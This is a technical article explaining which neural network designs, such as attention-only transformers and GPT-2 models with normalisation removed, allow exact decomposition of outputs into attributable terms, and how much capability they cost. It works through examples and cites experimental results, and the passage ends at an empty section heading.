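# Neural network designs that allow exact decomposition, and what they cost in capability

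## What exact decomposition means and how its cost is measured

An exact decomposition writes a neural network's output as a sum of terms, with no approximation error. The share of the output credited to one part, such as an input word or a concept, is that part's attribution. A linear regression can be decomposed this way. If it predicts house prices, for example, it adds a set amount for each square metre and each bedroom to get its prediction. A neural network computes its output through a long run of multiplications and additions, and in most networks nobody can say how much of the result each part supplied. Researchers have built several kinds of network, mostly language models, whose arithmetic makes exact sums available, but these designs tend to give up some accuracy or computing power.

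The usual alternative is to train an ordinary network first and explain it afterwards, but the explanation can then misdescribe the model. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch a fidelity gap. A probe, which is a small classifier that looks for a concept in the model's internal activity, may find one that the model never uses. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites that activity as a short list of features, reproduces it only approximately. Anyone auditing a model with these tools therefore has to check the explanation as well as the model. The explanation is less doubtful if the parts it describes belong to the computation itself, so that altering them alters the output. The paper uses this as its test for a built-in explanation, and says that models built this way tend to be less expressive and slower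 to train.

### The transformer as a running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table called the embedding gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers (3,072 numbers in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta). That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position in the text. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream.

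A layer contains attention heads and an MLP. An attention head moves information between positions. It scores how relevant each earlier token is to the present one, converts the scores into weights that sum to one (the attention pattern), uses these weights to average what it reads from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. Code usually stacks the results of a layer's many heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, but Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this equals running each head separately and adding the outputs. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, usually applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream.

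After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a set of output weights for each token in the vocabulary. The product is that token's logit, its score as a possible next token. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next, averaged over the text. If the right token has a logit of 4.2 and the only other token has 2.2, the model gives the right one a probability of 88%, and the loss for that prediction is 0.13.

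The final vector is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP. Because the output weights act linearly, each logit is a sum of contributions from the same parts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that this additive structure lets researchers split a prediction by component. Like most such accounts, theirs leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step that disturbs the sum in real models.

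### A worked example

Take a residual stream of only two numbers, three parts that write to it, and a token whose output weights are (2, 1).

| Part | Writes to the stream | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 2×1 + 1×0 = 2 |
| Second | (0.5, 1) | 2×0.5 + 1×1 = 2 |
| Third | (−0.2, 0.6) | 2×(−0.2) + 1×0.6 = 0.2 |
| Total | (1.3, 1.6) | 4.2 |

Adding the vectors first and then applying the output weights gives 2×1.3 + 1×1.6, which is again 4.2. The same rule applies to a single MLP neuron. The neuron writes a fixed vector scaled by its activation, so its direct contribution is its activation times the dot product of that vector with the token's output weights.

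Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A part that adds 2 to every token's logit therefore has an attribution of 2 for every token without changing any probability. For this reason, researchers often decompose the difference between two tokens' logits, which is also a sum of contributions from each part.

### Five questions about a sum

It helps to put the same questions to every design:

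- Does the sum add up to the output?
- Does it hold for one input at a time, or can someone read it from the weights for all inputs?
- How many terms does it have?
- Do the terms mean anything to a person?
- Does a term predict what happens when someone removes its part?

Any theory of a model can yield a decomposition that sums exactly to the model's output. We compute the part of the output that the theory accounts for, subtract it from the output, and list the difference as one more term. This last term is an unexplained remainder, and it may be nearly the whole output.

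A sum with no remainder can be exact for one input and wrong for others. Many nonlinear steps in a transformer multiply something linear by a factor that depends on the input. Swish, a common activation function, multiplies x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Freezing the factor at 0.88 makes the function linear and keeps it exact at x = 2, but at x = 1 the frozen version gives 0.88 instead of the true value, 0.73.

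Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied this trick to entire ordinary models, up to Llama 3.3 70B, by freezing the activation functions, attention patterns and normalisation at the values they take for one input. The model's final vector then equals a sum over the input tokens of a matrix times each token's embedding. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum matched the real output to about one part in a million. This is per-input exactness, meaning that the matrices are valid only for the input they were computed from and must be recomputed even for nearby inputs. Many standard models allow this with no loss of capability, so a new design that reduces capability has to offer more than per-input exactness to be justified.

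Weight-level exactness is the stronger property, in which the decomposition follows from the weights alone and holds for every input. The simplest example in Elhage and colleagues is a transformer with no layers. Multiplying its embedding table by its output weights gives a fixed table of scores for every possible next token after each current token.

The table still has to be read, and with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens it has 2.5 billion entries. Each entry has a clear meaning, such as how strongly "Barack" predicts "Obama", but nobody can take in the whole table. Elhage and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about a transformer with a single attention layer. They could write out its workings in full, which left no algorithmic mystery, but the result was far too large for anyone to hold in their head. The number of terms can also be a misleading measure of how easy a decomposition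 is to understand. In Golden's sums, a seven-word prompt yields only a handful of terms, but in Llama 3.2 3B each term contains a matrix of more than nine million numbers.

Short sums can also be meaningless. In the worked example, splitting the logit by coordinate of the stream instead of by part gives 2.6 from the first coordinate and 1.6 from the second. But these coordinates are arbitrary because, as Elhage and colleagues note, one can rotate the residual stream, and every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. If the rotation makes the first axis point along (2, 1), the same logit splits into 4.2 and 0. Both splits are exact and have only two terms, but a person can't learn anything from either about what the model computed.

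### Attribution and removal

The last of the five questions is, I think it fair to say, where intuition goes wrong most easily.

A part's attribution correctly measures its contribution to the logit, but it may not predict the effect of deleting that part, because later parts take their input from the stream and may change their outputs. In the worked example, the first part has an attribution of 2, so deleting it would lower the logit from 4.2 to 2.2 if the other parts' outputs stayed the same. But suppose the third part adds whatever brings the first coordinate to 1.3. With the first two parts in place, that coordinate is 1.5, so the third part writes −0.2, as in the table. Without the first part, the coordinate is 0.5, so the third part writes 0.8. The stream still ends at (1.3, 1.6), and the logit is still 4.2.

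Researchers call this self-repair, and in real models it is incomplete and noisy. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures it as the change in the logit after a removal minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. In the example, that is 0 − (−2) = 2, which is complete repair. Forecasts can also underestimate the effect of a removal. In the 32-layer model studied in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing an early layer had a large total effect although its direct effect was almost zero, because later layers use its output.

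The effects of removing neurons may be more orderly than they look. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gradually reduced the signal of one or two important neurons, instead of deleting them, while four language models judged statements true or false. The contribution of a later unit mostly changed linearly with the signal. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the important neurons even in the unmodified model. On this account, removing the important neurons reduces opposition that was already there, rather than activating a backup. The third part in the example is an opposing unit of this kind. An ordinary decomposition lists its contribution at full signal (0.2) but omits the slope, which is needed to predict how that contribution will change when the signal does.

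*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods that give each input feature a number can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether a model relies on a spurious feature, even when the numbers add up exactly. The result holds for any moderately rich class of models and any such method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the numbers add up to the change in output from some baseline, and linear means that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the best-known methods, meet both conditions. The theorem concerns lists of numbers for single inputs. A formula that holds for every input carries more information, which is a good reason to care about weight-level exactness.

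### Measuring the cost

The simplest method is to train the new design and an ordinary model on the same number of tokens and compare their losses. This can make a design that does more arithmetic per token look better than it is. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a design that needs twice the parameters to match an ordinary model's loss on the same tokens also needs twice the computation. Comparing losses at equal computation accounts for this difference.

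Benchmark scores, such as the share of exam questions answered correctly, are closer than the loss to what users care about. But small research models often score near chance on hard tests, which hides real differences between them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also found in *ArchSpace*, a public platform for testing model designs, that the lowest loss and the best benchmark score can come from different training recipes.

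The compute multiplier is how many times more computation a design needs to reach the same loss as an ordinary model, so developers can use it to budget. Papers about improvements usually report the inverse ratio. *LeRoPE* (2026), for instance, reports that a standard transformer needs 3.4% more computation to match one with a small change to how it encodes word positions. Developers use this sort of evidence to make decisions. Reflection tested each pretraining change for its 501-billion-parameter model at a series of model sizes and looked at the trend in compute efficiency, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

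### From loss to computation

Many papers on interpretable designs report only a difference in loss. This difference usually looks smaller than it is, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. Suppose loss falls as computation to the power −0.06, and a new design's loss ends 1% above that of an ordinary model trained with the same computation. To close the gap, the design needs m times as much computation, where m^(−0.06) = 1/1.01. This gives m = 1.01^(1/0.06) ≈ 1.18, or about 18% more computation.

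The answer depends on the exponent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) collects published values. Nearly all are close to 0.05 when the fitted curve is a pure power law, and points read off a chart in OpenAI's GPT-4 report give 0.067.

| Loss higher by | Multiplier, exponent 0.05 | Multiplier, exponent 0.06 | Multiplier, exponent 0.067 |
|---|---|---|---|
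| 1% | 1.22 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| 2% | 1.49 | 1.39 | 1.34 |
| 5% | 2.65 | 2.26 | 2.07 |
| 10% | 6.73 | 4.90 | 4.15 |

Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss cannot fall to zero with enough computation, as a pure power law implies. The better-founded form is L = E + K·C^(−γ), where C is computation, E is a floor that no model can get below, and K and γ are fitted constants. The widely used "Chinchilla" fit of 2022 has E = 1.69 and γ = 0.154. With those values, closing a 1% gap in loss takes 16% more computation at a loss of 3.0, 22% more at 2.5 and 50% more at 2.0. As the loss approaches the floor, each percent takes more computation to close, and the amount depends more heavily on the estimate of E.

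*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) gives a measured example from a different problem, duplicated training data. The worst patterns of duplication raised the loss by roughly 2 to 4%, equivalent to discarding 19 to 33% of the computation. The exact percentages are uncertain because the floor and exponent were estimated from only six training runs.

The gap in loss between two designs can shrink while the computation multiplier stays the same. If the designs share E and γ and differ only in K, the difference between their losses goes to zero as computation grows, but the multiplier equals the ratio of their K values raised to the power 1/γ at every scale. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) proves a result of this kind for two full architectures, assuming their exponents are equal. So an interpretable design that a paper finds "catching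 up" in loss at larger sizes may still need the same multiple of computation as it did at smaller ones.

If the exponents differ, the multiplier changes with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats it as a function of computation, so a single measurement gives only one point on the curve. Most interpretable designs have been tried only at small sizes, and extrapolating from those is risky. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found scaling estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when based on small models. The ArchSpace procedure is a reasonable standard for testing a design. Wang and colleagues compare each design with its baseline at five budgets, from 10^18 to 10^20 arithmetic operations, and then train billion-parameter models on about 160 billion tokens to see whether any gain lasts. They compare only finished runs,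 because rankings can reverse in the last phase of training.

Both models in that procedure use the same training data, validation data and tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Many published comparisons instead set a new design beside a well-known open model that someone else trained on another corpus. If the tokenizers differ, the losses per token are not in the same unit, since a token may cover more text in one model than in the other. Benchmark scores avoid that problem, but they still depend on the training data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that changing the pretraining data substantially shifted the relation between a model's loss on one body of text and its loss on another, while changing the architecture had little effect. Training an interpretable model on a better corpus can therefore hide all of the capability its design loses, while training it on a worse one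 can make the design seem to lose capability when it doesn't.

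## Attention-only transformers

Attention heads are easier to decompose exactly than MLPs. Once the positions a head attends to are known, the rest of its computation is linear, whereas an ordinary MLP applies a nonlinear function to each of its neurons. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trained language models with at most two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, to see how much of such a model they could read from its weights. They had made much less progress with MLPs, and called leaving them out a major weakness. They also ignored normalisation.

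### From a product to a sum

A one-layer model of this kind performs three steps: it embeds the tokens, runs the heads and applies the output weights. The middle step adds the heads' outputs to a stream that already holds the embeddings. It therefore has the form 1 + h1 + h2 + …, where the 1 stands for the embedding passing through unchanged. Multiplying out the three steps works as it does in school algebra:

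u × (1 + h1 + h2) × e = u·e + u·h1·e + u·h2·e

Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, because each term is a route from the tokens to the logits. The direct path, u·e, skips the heads and is the same kind of two-token table that makes up a model with no layers. Every other term passes through one head. For the logits at position i, the full sum is

logits(i) = W_U·W_E·t(i) + Σ_h Σ_j A_h(i, j) · W_U·W_h·W_E·t(j)

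Here t(j) is the token at position j, W_E is the embedding table and W_U is the output weight matrix. A_h(i, j) is the share of head h's attention at position i that goes to position j, and W_h is the matrix that maps what the head reads to what it writes. With 12 heads, the logits are exactly the sum of 13 terms.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

Two separate products of weight matrices determine what each head does. The query-key (QK) circuit gives a score to every pair of a present token and an earlier token, and softmax turns these scores into the attention pattern, which sets how much the head attends to each earlier token. The output-value (OV) circuit, W_U·W_h·W_E, gives the amount by which each earlier token would change the logit of each possible next token if the head attended to it fully. Each circuit is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary,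 and anyone with the weights can compute it without running the model.

Together, the two tables show patterns of the form "A … B C", which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. If A appeared earlier and the current token is B, the head makes C more likely. For example, when "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token was "K", one head raised "nes", as in "Knesset". Most heads used much of their capacity for copying, which means they raised the logit of the token they attended to where that token could plausibly come next. By a summary measure based on eigenvalues, 10 of the 12 heads in one model did significant copying, although Elhage and colleagues warn that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but don't prove it.

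The tables also explain some odd mistakes. A head stores its three-token patterns in two tables of pairs, so it can't treat every combination separately. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors by reading the weights, and an attribution for a single input could not have predicted them.

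### Competition for attention

A one-layer model does not simply add up skip-trigrams, because each head's attention weights must sum to one, so more attention to one token means less for the others. Suppose the present token is "in", and a head gives "keep" a score of 2 and the only other token a score of 0. Softmax then gives "keep" 88% of the attention. If the OV entry from "keep" to "mind" is 3, the head adds 2.64 to the logit of "mind". If we add a third token with a score of 4, the share of "keep" falls to 12% and the head adds only 0.35, even if the new token's OV entries are all zero. Training could use this effect to silence a head where its patterns don't help, for example by making a head that is useful only in news articles attend to programming keywords.

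A single attention layer can compute things that no sum of skip-trigrams can. Suppose the first token is A or B, the second is C or D, and the right continuation is "yes" after AC or BD and "no" after AD or BC. In a sum of skip-trigrams, each token would add a fixed amount to the lead of "yes" over "no". The "yes" cases require A + C > 0 and B + D > 0, so the four amounts would have a positive sum. The "no" cases require A + D < 0 and B + C < 0, so the same sum would also have to be negative, which is impossible. Two attention heads can produce the right continuations. The first attends to B if it is present and writes nothing. If B is absent, it attends to C or D and writes "yes" for C and "no" for D. The second attends to A if it is present and writes nothing. If A is absent, it attends to C or D and writes "no" for C and "yes" for D.

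The two tables have weight-level exactness, but the sum built from them has only per-input exactness because its coefficients are the attention weights, which depend nonlinearly on the whole context. Freezing the attention weights at their values for one input, as Golden did in full-size models, makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. A designer would have to replace softmax to avoid the need for freezing.

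### Two layers and induction heads

In a two-layer model, second-layer heads can use the output of first-layer heads. Expanding (1 + second-layer heads) × (1 + first-layer heads) gives the direct path, one term per head, and one term for every pair of a first-layer and a second-layer head. With 12 heads in each layer, this gives 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms. Elhage and colleagues call the pairs virtual attention heads because they behave like extra heads. For example, if both heads in a pair attend to the previous token, the pair moves information from two tokens back.

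Elhage and colleagues tested whether the virtual heads mattered by saving the attention patterns from an ordinary run and forcing the model to reuse them in further runs. The first of these allowed only the direct path, and each later run allowed paths through one more head than the last. The fall in loss from one run to the next measured how much the longer paths contributed. The virtual heads had little effect on the loss, and the terms most worth studying were those of single heads in the second layer.

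The first layer did have a large influence on those heads, but through their attention patterns. A second-layer head computes its scores from a stream that the first layer has already written to, so a first-layer head can change where it looks. In this way two-layer models develop what Elhage and colleagues call induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the present token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Take a text that mentions "Mrs Potter" early on and has now reached "Mrs" a second time:

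1. At the position of "Potter", a first-layer head attends to the previous token and records in the stream that "Mrs" came just before.
2. At the second "Mrs", a second-layer head gives a high score to any position that has "Mrs" recorded as its predecessor. It therefore attends to "Potter".
3. The OV circuit of this second head copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "Potter".

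Induction heads work even if the model hasn't learned that "Potter" is a likely word after "Mrs". Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions. They later corrected part of their account because a software bug had hidden some interactions between heads. Two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

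Researchers still use models this small as test objects. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studies one with three million parameters and two layers of eight heads each. Earlier work had identified two previous-token heads and two induction heads in this model.

Induction heads also show how an exact sum can be misleading. In the "Mrs Potter" case, the path expansion attributes the rise in the logit of "Potter" to the induction head. It may attribute almost none of the rise to the previous-token head, because that head affects the prediction through the induction head's attention pattern, which the expansion treats as fixed. However, deleting the previous-token head leaves the induction head with nothing to match, and the prediction fails.

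One can also expand the attention scores. With 12 heads in the first layer, the current token and the earlier token it is compared with each have 13 possible sources, so each second-layer head has 169 terms, all inside a softmax. Researchers have no settled way to explain attention patterns in large models. A later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability articles, describes training substitute networks to imitate attention layers. The researchers had many possible training objectives and no clear quantitative way to compare them.

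### How the number of paths grows

At each layer, a path either goes through one of the heads or skips the layer. A model with H heads in each of L layers therefore has (1 + H)^L paths. With 12 layers of 12 heads, as in the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, there are 13^12 paths, or about 2.3 × 10^13. A program that listed a million paths a second would need about nine months to list them all, and the attention weights along those paths would apply to only one input.

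Many of the paths may be negligible, as the virtual heads were in the two-layer model. But Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, where they vastly outnumber ordinary heads. Stopping the expansion early, with one term per head plus the embedding, gives 145 terms in the same 12-layer model. This sum is just as exact and far shorter, but it leaves the input to each head unexplained.

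### What removing the MLPs costs

MLPs hold about two thirds of an ordinary transformer's parameters, not counting the embedding. Elhage and colleagues thought their method could explain less than the remaining third, because many heads interact with MLPs. One response is to use MLPs that the expansion can pass through, such as bilinear layers. Another is to train models without MLPs, which makes sense only if this doesn't reduce their capability much.

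Deleting the MLPs from a model reduces both its parameters and its computation, so researchers have to choose what to hold equal when they compare it with a standard model. The best evidence comes from *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* by Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026). They trained a 20-layer attention-only model with 24 million parameters and compared it with three standard models of the same width. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design, and the main runs used 105 billion tokens from a synthetic corpus rich in written-out reasoning. The attention-only model reached a loss of 2.069.

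| What the standard model matches | Its layers | Its parameters | Its computation per token, relative to attention-only | Its loss | Its lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 20 | 87 million | 1.8 | 1.598 | 0.470 |
| Computation | 9 | 43 million | 1.0 | 1.806 | 0.263 |
| Parameters | 4 | 24 million | 0.5 | 2.065 | 0.006 |

The 0.006 lead comes from pairs of runs that started from the same random seed, so it differs slightly from the gap between the averages. It leaves out one pair in which the standard model became unstable near the end of training.

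Ndubuaku and colleagues conclude that MLPs help mostly because of their parameters rather than their form, at least on this kind of text. With enough layers, an attention-only model can close nearly all of the gap with a standard transformer. It takes about twice the computation, though, because it has 20 attention layers instead of four, and each one compares every token with the tokens before it.

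In the same table, the attention-only model's loss is 14.5% higher at equal computation, which also gives a multiplier of about two if the scaling exponent is about 0.2. The standard model's results imply that exponent, since going from four layers to nine roughly doubled its computation and cut its loss by 12.5%. The usual exponents of 0.05 to 0.067 would give a multiplier of roughly 8 to 15, but they describe models that grow along with their training data. These models were tiny and were all trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, so adding parameters helped far more than it normally would.

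I don't expect the figure of two to hold at other sizes. The extra computation depends on the ratio of context length (here 2,048 tokens) to model width (512 numbers), so it would shrink in a wider model and grow with longer contexts. Adding attention layers also increases memory use during text generation. Each layer has to store vectors for every earlier token, so 20 layers need five times as much of this storage as four.

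The comparison at equal parameters may also favor the attention-only design. With the width fixed at 512, the standard model had only four layers, and Ndubuaku and colleagues report no results for a narrower, deeper one. At the smallest size they tested, the standard model had just two layers and did worse by 0.045. From 16 million to 57 million non-embedding parameters, with 31.5 billion training tokens, the standard model did consistently better, by about 0.02.

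The remaining gap is concentrated in predictions that rely on knowledge stored in the model's weights. The attention-only model did worse on the opening question of a document, where the context offers little help. It did better when the context contained the answer, scoring 74% on SciQ, a science test that supplies a supporting passage, against 66% for the standard model of equal size. Ndubuaku and colleagues reasoned that web text requires more predictions from stored knowledge, and forecast a gap of 0.02 to 0.05 before training a pair of models on it. They measured 0.040. This is decent evidence that MLPs mainly supply stored knowledge, though the researchers revised their explanation to this one after an earlier forecast about where the gap would appear had failed.

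Theoretical results are mixed on whether attention can store knowledge in as few parameters as MLPs can. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) found in experiments with invented facts that a small model could trade MLP parameters for attention parameters and still recall nearly everything, provided the attention part was large enough. However, the attention-only construction in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) needs parameters in proportion to the number of associations it stores, while a known construction with deep stacks of MLPs and attention needs only about the square root of that number. If trained models behave similarly, the number of extra parameters needed to replace MLPs would grow with the amount of knowledge a model has to store. Ndubuaku and colleagues expect a wider gap for larger models trained on knowledge-heavy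 data.

Two comparisons from 2025 used larger models and weaker controls. *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* compared a 122-million-parameter attention-only model with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, both trained on the same web text. The attention-only model had a higher loss on Wikipedia articles (4.19 against 4.13) and on LAMBADA, a set of passages from novels (4.42 against 4.32), but a lower loss on the Penn Treebank, which contains older news text (5.52 against 5.75). A simpler version, in which each head uses one shared matrix for all its operations, needed 182 million parameters to reach a loss of 4.22 on Wikipedia.

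*Attention Is Not All You Need* (Gerber, 2025) reports a larger penalty. With about 322 million parameters in each model, removing the MLPs' linear layers and widening the model to compensate raised the loss from 4.26 to 4.50 on book text and from 3.00 to 3.33 on Wikipedia. Adding depth instead gave losses of 4.72 and 3.51, which is worse than deleting the layers without compensating. But these models saw only about 37 million and 131 million training tokens, and Gerber trained each one once, without tuning its learning rate separately. Ndubuaku and colleagues found that their attention-only model failed to train unless they normalised the vectors that heads compare, so Gerber's deep models may have suffered mostly from unstable training. Gerber's models also kept an activation function in every layer, so freezing the attention patterns would not make them linear.

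No matched comparison of attention-only and standard transformers appears to have been published at a billion parameters or more. The most careful one stops at 87 million, where models score at chance on broad knowledge tests such as MMLU, so extrapolating from it to current models would be rash. It compensates for the missing MLPs with more attention layers, which adds paths to the decomposition. With eight heads per layer, four layers have 6,561 paths and twenty have 9^20, about 1.2 × 10^19.

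### Moving the MLP into attention

*Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues, 2019) tries to keep what MLPs do but express it as attention. In its "all-attention" network, each head can attend to the tokens in the context and to a set of learned vectors that are the same for every text. These persistent vectors take over the MLPs' role of storing general knowledge.

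The results were good for their time. On enwik8, which tests character-by-character prediction of Wikipedia text, the all-attention network with 114 million parameters matched a transformer with 209 million at 0.98 bits per character. On text8, a similar test, it was slightly behind, at 1.08 against 1.07. It also beat a somewhat larger standard model at predicting whole words, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 20.6 against 24.0, but it used a learned attention span that the other model lacked. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues removed the persistent vectors, leaving a plain attention-only model, it performed poorly. They did not use the freed parameters to add layers, a step that later closed most of the gap for Ndubuaku and colleagues.

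An all-attention network's output is still an exact sum when its attention patterns are frozen, because each persistent vector adds a fixed vector times an attention weight. But the larger networks have 36 layers, 8 heads per layer and 2,048 persistent vectors per head, which adds almost 590,000 terms to the sum, and someone would still have to work out what each vector means.

Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, showed how to convert a trained transformer into an attention-only one. Their construction replaces each MLP neuron with a tiny attention head that can attend only to its own position and to one extra token with a value of zero. For a neuron with input x, the head scores its own position 0 and the extra token −x. Softmax then gives its own position a weight exactly equal to the factor by which the Swish function multiplies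 x. When x = 2, that weight is about 0.88, so the head outputs 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, the same as the neuron.

The conversion is exact for Swish, so the model's output doesn't change and it loses no capability. For GELU, another common activation function, the conversion is approximate, with an error of at most about 0.02 in each neuron's activation. It doesn't cover the gated MLPs in many recent models, which multiply the activation by a further linear function of the input. The converted model would probably take more computation to run, because the new heads calculate many scores and then discard them. Huben and Morris did not train or time a converted model.

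The larger problem is the number of heads the conversion adds. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers, and converting it would add 49,152 more to every layer. Its MLPs have twice as many parameters as its attention layers, but they would become about 500 times as many heads. A full path expansion of the converted model would have roughly 10^641 terms.

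## Removing normalisation and keeping the residual stream additive

Normalisation is the one nonlinear step left in an attention-only model with frozen attention patterns, and Elhage and colleagues ignored it. A real transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each attention layer, each MLP and the output weights. GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers, does this 25 times. This keeps training stable, but it makes the effect of each part depend on all the others.

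The two common kinds of normalisation are RMSNorm and LayerNorm. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average of its squared coordinates), then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and also applies learned constants. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, while Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek's models use RMSNorm, according to *Transformers without Normalization* (2025). The subtraction and the constants are linear, so one can fold them into neighbouring weight matrices. One can't fold in the division, because the divisor changes with every input.

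### An attribution that adds up and misleads

In the earlier example, three parts wrote to a stream that ended at (1.3, 1.6), and a token with output weights (2, 1) got a logit of 4.2. RMSNorm divides the stream by √((1.3² + 1.6²)/2) = 1.458, so the logit becomes 2.88. Each part's contribution divided by the same 1.458 gives its share of the new logit, and these shares add up to it exactly. The last two columns show the effect of removing a part and recomputing the divisor, with the other parts' outputs unchanged.

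| Part | Attribution | Logit without the part | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.37 | 1.91 | −0.97 |
| Second | 1.37 | 3.11 | +0.23 |
| Third | 0.14 | 3.14 | +0.26 |

The first and second parts have equal attributions, but removing the first lowers the logit, while removing the second raises it. The second part adds 2 to the logit before the division, but it also doubles the size of the vector, which halves what the other parts contribute. Without it, the stream is (0.8, 0.6), the divisor is 0.707, and the logit is 2.2/0.707 = 3.11. This is not self-repair, since no other part has changed its output.

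The error is large in real models too. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured it for every attention head in GPT-2 Small. They computed each head's attribution with the divisor frozen, then found the head's true direct effect by subtracting its output from the final vector and recomputing the logit. On average, the attribution missed the true effect by 49% of that effect's typical size.

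### Fine-tuning normalisation out of GPT-2

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced the divisor with a constant. This is less drastic than it sounds, because the divisor varies little from token to token. The exceptions are the first token of a text and the marker between documents, where it is much larger. Even so, fixing all the divisors at once broke the model beyond repair. Heimersheim therefore fixed them a few at a time and kept training the model so that it could adjust:

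1. the normalisation before each MLP, one layer at a time;
2. the normalisation that feeds the attention scores;
3. the normalisation that feeds what the heads copy, which was more sensitive;
4. the final normalisation, before the output weights;
5. the separate constants for first tokens and document markers.

The loss jumped at many of these steps and then recovered. The procedure took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. The best model had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, compared with 2.966 for a GPT-2 Small fine-tuned in the same way with its normalisation intact. On the Pile, a more varied collection, the loss was 2.900 without normalisation and 2.850 with it. Heimersheim estimated that a gap of 0.05 is like shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million, and did not expect developers to accept it in a commercial model.

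Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The larger models needed an extra training penalty that pushed the final vectors at different positions towards the same size. The table shows how much removing normalisation increased the loss, compared with models fine-tuned for the same number of steps with normalisation. The filtered Pile leaves out sequences containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as control characters.

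| Model | Loss added on OpenWebText | Loss added on the filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.067 | 0.065 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.025 | 0.063 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.025 | 0.017 |

Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. For GPT-2 XL, the gap is 1% of the loss on OpenWebText, which corresponds to 16 to 22% more training computation at the usual scaling exponents.

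Removing normalisation can also cause severe failures on a few inputs. GPT-2 XL without normalisation had a mean loss of 130 on the unfiltered Pile, although its median loss was close to the original model's. Baroni and colleagues attribute the high mean to a handful of sequences on which the model was extremely overconfident. GPT-2 Medium showed a milder but more general overconfidence, with predictions more concentrated on a few tokens and confidence that matched its accuracy less well.

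### What became exact

With no division left, the error in the heads' attributions fell from 49% to zero. Subtracting a head's output from the final vector now changes the logit by the amount of the head's attribution. The full effect of removing the head can still differ because of self-repair. The MLPs and the softmax inside attention remain nonlinear, so removing normalisation does not make the decomposition exact at the level of weights.

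Removing normalisation did not make attribution patching more accurate. This method uses a model's gradients to estimate what would happen if an internal activation from a run on one prompt were inserted into a run on another. Researchers use it because it estimates the effects for all activations at once, while testing each insertion is slow. Many researchers blamed normalisation for the method's errors. Baroni and colleagues compared the estimates with real insertions on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small had to identify which person a sentence referred to. The errors were about as large without normalisation as with it, so they probably come from the other nonlinear steps.

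Removing normalisation also disabled the confidence neurons, a few neurons in the last MLP that make predictions more or less certain by changing the divisor. Suppose a neuron adds (−1, 2) to the stream in the example. Its attribution is 2×(−1) + 1×2 = 0, but the stream becomes (0.3, 3.6), the divisor rises to 2.55, and the logit drops from 2.88 to 1.64. A neuron that does this to every token's logit flattens the probabilities without favouring any token. Replacing the activations of the top three such neurons with their averages raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but made no difference in the version without normalisation. The loss of these neurons' effect may explain part of the overconfidence, although Baroni and colleagues suspect other causes as well.

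### Gated MLPs and the final normalisation

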